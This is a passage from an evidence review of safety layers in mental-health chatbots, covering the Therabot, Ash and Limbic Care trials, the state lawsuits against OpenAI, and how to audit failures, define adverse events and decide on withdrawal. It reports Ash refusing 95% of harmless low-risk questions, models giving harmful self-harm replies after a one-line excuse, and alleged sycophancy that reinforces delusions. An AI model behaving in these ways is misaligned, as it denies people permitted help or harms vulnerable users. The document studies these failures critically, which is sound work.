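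For four weeks, Therabot prompted participants to use it every day, and they could then keep using it without prompts for another four weeks. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from C4TBH, the Dartmouth research centre behind the app, reports that 95% of the group used it. On average, these participants sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with the app.

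Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among people using Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages compare participants with their own starting point, and some would have improved anyway. All three groups also improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks, which is stronger evidence of a benefit. Dartmouth likens the improvement to that from outpatient therapy, but the trial didn't assign anyone to a therapist or another app, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's particular design.

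Therabot's automatic safety layer used a crisis detection model to screen messages. If the model found signs of suicidal thinking, the app displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. Clinicians also supervised all of the chatbot's replies. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice.

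If Therabot sent one reply per message, it wrote about 26,000 replies, and staff corrected roughly one in 2,000. This is a low rate, but it means one correction for every eight participants. An earlier version was less reliable. Psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, says more than 90% of that version's replies followed good therapeutic practice, so up to one in ten did not.

The trial tested Therabot together with the staff who monitored it. Staff corrected medical advice it gave and responded to the 15 safety concerns, so nobody knows what harm would have followed if they had not stepped in. To test the automatic layer alone, researchers would have to record what it detected before staff intervened, then compare this with clinicians' own reading of the conversations. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, said no generative system was ready to work fully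 autonomously in mental health.

A large service could not copy this arrangement. If 100,000 people used Therabot as much as the participants did, they would send about 440,000 messages a day. Clinicians who spent ten seconds on each reply would need more than 1,200 hours a day in total. Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that reviewing every reply by hand can scale, and suggest using software to select conversations for people to check.

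### Two safeguards in one app

The mental-health app Ash uses software to monitor every conversation. *Beyond Simulations*, published in January 2026, describes two safeguards in the app that run in parallel. One is the conversational model, which can recognise a risk and offer crisis resources in its reply. Its developers trained it on anonymised psychotherapy data and expert annotations.

The other safeguard is a separate classifier with two stages. A fast model flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks those flags. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns. Because the classifier alone controls the banner, a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see crisis resources while the conversation continues normally.

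The researchers first compared Ash's conversational model, without the classifier, with three general-purpose models from OpenAI. In one test, each model responded 100 times to each of 30 questions about suicide. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. The table shows the share of responses that answered directly.

| Clinicians' risk rating | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
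|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 27% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Medium | 18% | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| High | 0% | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| Very high | 0.2% | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |

Ash was clearly safer on high-risk questions, but it also avoided direct answers to 95% of the very-low-risk ones, which included requests for public statistics. *Beyond Simulations* concludes that Ash adjusted its directness to the risk more appropriately than the other models. The figures don't support this in the comparison with GPT-5, whose share of direct answers fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the risk rose. Ash was cautious almost everywhere, and it answered more medium-risk questions than very-low-risk ones.

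An indirect reply can still be good, since a mental-health app has reason to ask why someone wants to know. However, the study's summary counts direct answers to all 30 questions as "enabling or harmful content", even when they give harmless statistics, which makes the general-purpose models look more dangerous than they were.

Another test is more informative because it measured harmful content. The models received 30 requests related to self-harm, eating disorders or drug use, each followed by a message giving a harmless-sounding reason for it.

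| Share of harmful replies | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics, first reply | 6% | 20% | 52% | 43% |
| All topics, after the excuse | 12% | 31% | 69% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide, first reply | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Self-harm and suicide, after the excuse | 10% | 13% | 54% | 23% |

Ash did best in every row, but adding a one-line excuse to the request raised its rate of harmful replies about self-harm from 0.4% to 10%, nearly as high as GPT-5's. The self-harm figures come from only ten different requests, each repeated 100 times. On two easier sets of dangerous requests, every model replied safely at least 98.9% of the time, so those tests can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

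### Auditing 20,000 conversations

The researchers then sampled 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. They used a language model as a judge to check each conversation four times for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Two clinical psychologists reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifier had not. The researchers required one flag in four checks for this review in September and three in December.

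| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and the model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The September batch shows how useful the second safeguard was. If all 300 conversations the classifier detected involved a real risk, there were 345 risky conversations in total, and the classifier's recall was 87%. The conversational model covered another 42, which raises recall to 99%.

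One example suggests why the two safeguards made different mistakes. A user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages because none explicitly mentioned self-harm. The conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

All three failures concerned self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash talked with the user until the urge to self-harm passed, and the user left a grateful comment. The researchers describe these as edge cases. The third conversation may have ended better than many that counted as successes because a helpline number appeared.

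The figure of 99% is optimistic, partly because nobody reviewed the 300 conversations that the classifier had detected. Of the conversations that the psychologists did review, 84% involved no risk. The 300 were probably more reliable, since two detectors had agreed on them. But if only half of them involved a real risk, the classifier's recall would fall to 77%, while the combined figure for the two safeguards would still be 98%. This problem therefore affects the combined estimate much less than the estimate for the classifier alone.

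Missed cases among the other conversations could lower combined recall further. The psychologists read none of the 9,424 conversations in the September batch that the judge had not flagged. If one in 1,000 of these contained a risk that both safeguards had missed, there would be about nine more failures and combined recall would fall to 97%. The judge and the classifier's second stage are both language models, so they may well miss some of the same messages. December's clean result is also limited evidence, because under the stricter rule the psychologists did not review conversations with only one or two flags.

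*Beyond Simulations* reports an end-to-end failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations, and excluding them raises the rate to at least 0.56%. The paper acknowledges that the true rate could be higher than its estimate.

Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They had outside collaborators and approval from a university ethics board, and they published enough detail for others to recalculate the results. An independent team might still have defined failure more strictly. People who consent to research may also differ from those who refuse.

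The failure rate was much lower in the audit than in the benchmark tests, and the researchers conclude from this that tests can misestimate real performance. They may be right, but the audit and the benchmarks measured different things. The benchmarks counted direct or harmful replies, while the audit checked whether a user at risk got crisis resources. A conversation with both a helpline number and a harmful remark would have passed the audit. The audit also did not measure false alarms, or whether anyone used the resources and was safer afterwards.

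### Choosing the app and being assigned to it

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that followed 244 patients in group therapy at five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Clinicians led the groups and assigned exercises, which patients could do either on ordinary worksheets or with the chatbot in Limbic Care, an app for exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Of the 244 patients, 150 chose the app.

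The app users' dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower than the worksheet group's, and their recovery rate was 25 points higher. But people who download an app for their therapy homework may already be more motivated than those who don't. Heavier app use went with better attendance, possibly because patients who stay in therapy longer have more time to use the app. By the sixth week, only 19% of the app group were still using the app's exercises.

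McFadyen, Habicht and others from the same company then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026). For six weeks, 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression used either Limbic Care or a digital workbook, without a clinician. Those given the app spent about four times as long using it as the others spent on the workbook, but their symptoms did not improve more. Depression scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups. Much of the apparent benefit in the NHS study may therefore have come from differences between the patients who chose the app and those who did not, although the app could also work better alongside a therapist.

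The NHS study reported no safety outcomes, so its good recovery rates provide little evidence about Limbic Care's safety layer. In the randomised trial, by contrast, participants in both groups reported every week whether they had experienced any new adverse physical or mental health event, and researchers read each description. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one event.

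The 37% might have looked alarming without the workbook group, but the comparison suggests that most of these events were ordinary troubles over six weeks, such as infections, family conflicts and stress at work. Of the 190 events in the app group, one (0.5%, although the paper prints 0.05%) included a negative comment about the app, which had not relieved the person's work stress. No event met the standard definition of a serious event. Users rated 1,222 conversations and marked only one as harmful, which a therapist judged benign.

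These results support Limbic Care's safety for people with mild or moderate problems, but they provide little evidence about its crisis detection because the trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. Although there were no serious events among the 322 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. A yes-or-no question about the past week is also unlikely to detect growing reliance, because someone who enjoys a chatbot's company may not consider that reliance an adverse event.

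### Pilots and systems that are not chatbots

Smaller studies mainly show that close supervision is workable. In a 2026 pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call. The developers had deliberately made the classifier very sensitive and had excluded people at higher risk. If they included such people, more of the alerts would be real, and each would probably take longer to handle.

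In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of chatbot-assisted group therapy for students, therapists monitored the exchanges, but no alerts occurred. There may have been nothing to detect, or the software may have missed something. Evidence from the Korean diary app with SLIP and ETHICS is also inconclusive, because its ten users wrote too few entries to reveal a rare failure.

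*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3% said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If they are right, a safety layer that ended every conversation about suicide might have prevented that help. But a survey of current users leaves out people who stopped using the app because it made them worse, and it can't show what would have happened without the app.

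The same review describes a pilot trial in hospital emergency departments, where patients at risk of suicide used a tablet app called Jaspr Health. App users received more of the recommended elements of suicide care, were less agitated and were more satisfied than patients without it. The trial supports using software to deliver a planned set of steps with medical staff nearby, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could do the same for someone alone at home.

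There is even less evidence for systems that adapt without conversation. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe ExpandXR, which places computer-generated characters in augmented reality for exposure therapy and uses a language model to generate their words. The therapist watches throughout and can change the intensity or end the scene, so the therapist is the most important part of its safety layer. The spider program discussed earlier had no therapist to overrule it, but its volunteers were not phobic. The Oralytics and MiWaves trials revealed faults in adaptive software, but those apps controlled only whether to send a prompt.

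### What the lawsuits allege

None of these trials covers a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Some of the most serious claims about such systems come from lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 with the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts.

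Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They also say that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks, in breach of state consumer protection laws. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties.

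According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. The company said no system could be perfect and that it would keep working with experts and the states. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Even if every account in the complaints is accurate, the cases can't show how common such harm is, because lawyers choose them for their severity. OpenAI's answer is also limited as evidence, because a list of safeguards doesn't show how well they work. The suits could still be informative if the courts order OpenAI to hand over its records, because outsiders might then learn whether a classifier had detected the danger in a particular conversation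 and what the system did next.

The money at stake in lawsuits may also change how companies treat safety data. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A company that expects to be sued could investigate failures more thoroughly, or it could avoid recording them. Clear duties to monitor and report failures would make them harder to leave unrecorded.

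### Deciding what counts as an adverse event

Olisaeloka and colleagues report that an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended monitoring generative mental-health tools after release, defining adverse events in ways that suit AI, and providing a route to human help in a crisis. The definitions have to come first because they determine which events the monitoring will detect.

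The number of safety problems reported for the same 106 people in the Therabot trial depends on which events are counted. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* states that the trial had no adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues count 13 occasions when staff corrected inappropriate replies. Adding the 15 interventions over safety concerns would bring the total to 28.

A developer could avoid this confusion by recording four kinds of event separately:

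| Kind of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm to the user | A suicide attempt, or a lasting rise in distress, during use or in the month afterwards |
| System failure | A confirmed risk that got no suitable response, or a reply with dangerous information |
| Harm from the safety layer | A mistaken alert that tells an abusive parent about a teenager's messages |
| Near miss | A risk that one safeguard missed and another caught |

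Staff should record harm to users whether or not the system seems to have caused it, and assess the cause later. Otherwise they may dismiss a suicide attempt because the last conversation looked normal. The Limbic trial's workbook group shows the value of a comparison group, which released products usually lack. A company can create one by giving a new feature to a random half of its users first and asking both halves the same questions.

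Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than failures. By these definitions, the Ash audit found 3 failures and 77 near misses. Three cases are too few to reveal a pattern, but 77 might show, for example, that the classifier performs poorly on slang while the conversational model is still responding safely.

### Looking for missed cases

To find the conversations its detectors missed, a company has to read a random sample of unflagged conversations as well as the flagged ones.

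Suppose a company screens 10,000 conversations and flags 500, and reviewers confirm a risk in 350 of these. They also read 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged conversations and find two with a risk. Each of the two represents 9.5 conversations, so the screening missed an estimated 19. Its estimated recall is 350 ÷ 369, or 95%. Without the extra reading, the company would have found no misses.

But two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true number of missed conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 69, which puts recall between 84% and 99%. Reviewers can narrow the range by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. They still have to read some of the others and weight each group by its size, or they will overlook people whose messages showed no sign of danger that the detector could pick up.

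Reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy. The Ash researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had consented. A company could do the same, but the people who refuse may be the ones with the most to hide. It could partly make up for this by asking all users, including those who refused, short questions about how they are and whether the app has ever made things worse.

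### Checking again after a model changes

When a model changes, retesting the classifier alone is not enough, because the new model may cover fewer of the cases that the classifier misses. In September 2025, Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in 42 of the 45 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. If the company replaced it with a model that did so in only 60% of such cases, failures would rise from 3 to 18 per 10,000 conversations. A dashboard that counted the classifier's banners would not show this increase, because the classifier would still detect as many cases as before.

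The company should therefore test the whole system again after any change to the model, its instructions or a detection threshold. It can first run the old and new versions on the same set of past conversations, then give the new version to a small share of users. That share has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. In 1,000 conversations, the weaker model in this example would cause about two failures on average, but the company would have a 17% chance of seeing none.

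Some changes to a system come from its model supplier. Limbic Care, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of the NHS study. A company that rents its model should find out how much notice it will get before the supplier changes or retires it. It should also record which version handled each conversation, so that it can trace the cause of any rise in failures.

### When to withdraw a system

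A company should decide before release which results would make it withdraw a system, because agreeing on a limit will be harder once users and revenue depend on the product. Clinical trials already work this way. Midway through the Limbic trial, for example, the researchers checked whether safety concerns required them to stop early.

Some events justify immediate action after a single case, such as a reply that helps someone plan a suicide or a crisis button that doesn't work. For less severe failures, the company needs a threshold. Suppose it normally finds 3 failures in each batch of 10,000 conversations and suspends the current version if it finds 8 or more. Chance alone would cause a needless suspension in about 1% of batches. The company would almost always detect a rise to 18 failures, but it would detect a rise to 6 only about a quarter of the time. To detect a smaller, lasting rise,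 it could add up the excess over several batches with the cumulative-sum method described earlier.

The company might also take a narrower step than a full shutdown, such as returning to the previous model, switching off role-play or not accepting new users while it investigates. Someone outside the product team should have the authority to order these steps, and engineers should rehearse them so that they can, for example, restore a previous version quickly.

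If the company has to withdraw a companion or therapy app, it should not do so overnight. Some users may have no one else to talk to, and losing the app could put them at risk. Unless the danger is immediate, the company can give users notice, help them choose a person or service to contact, and keep the crisis resources available after the conversations end.
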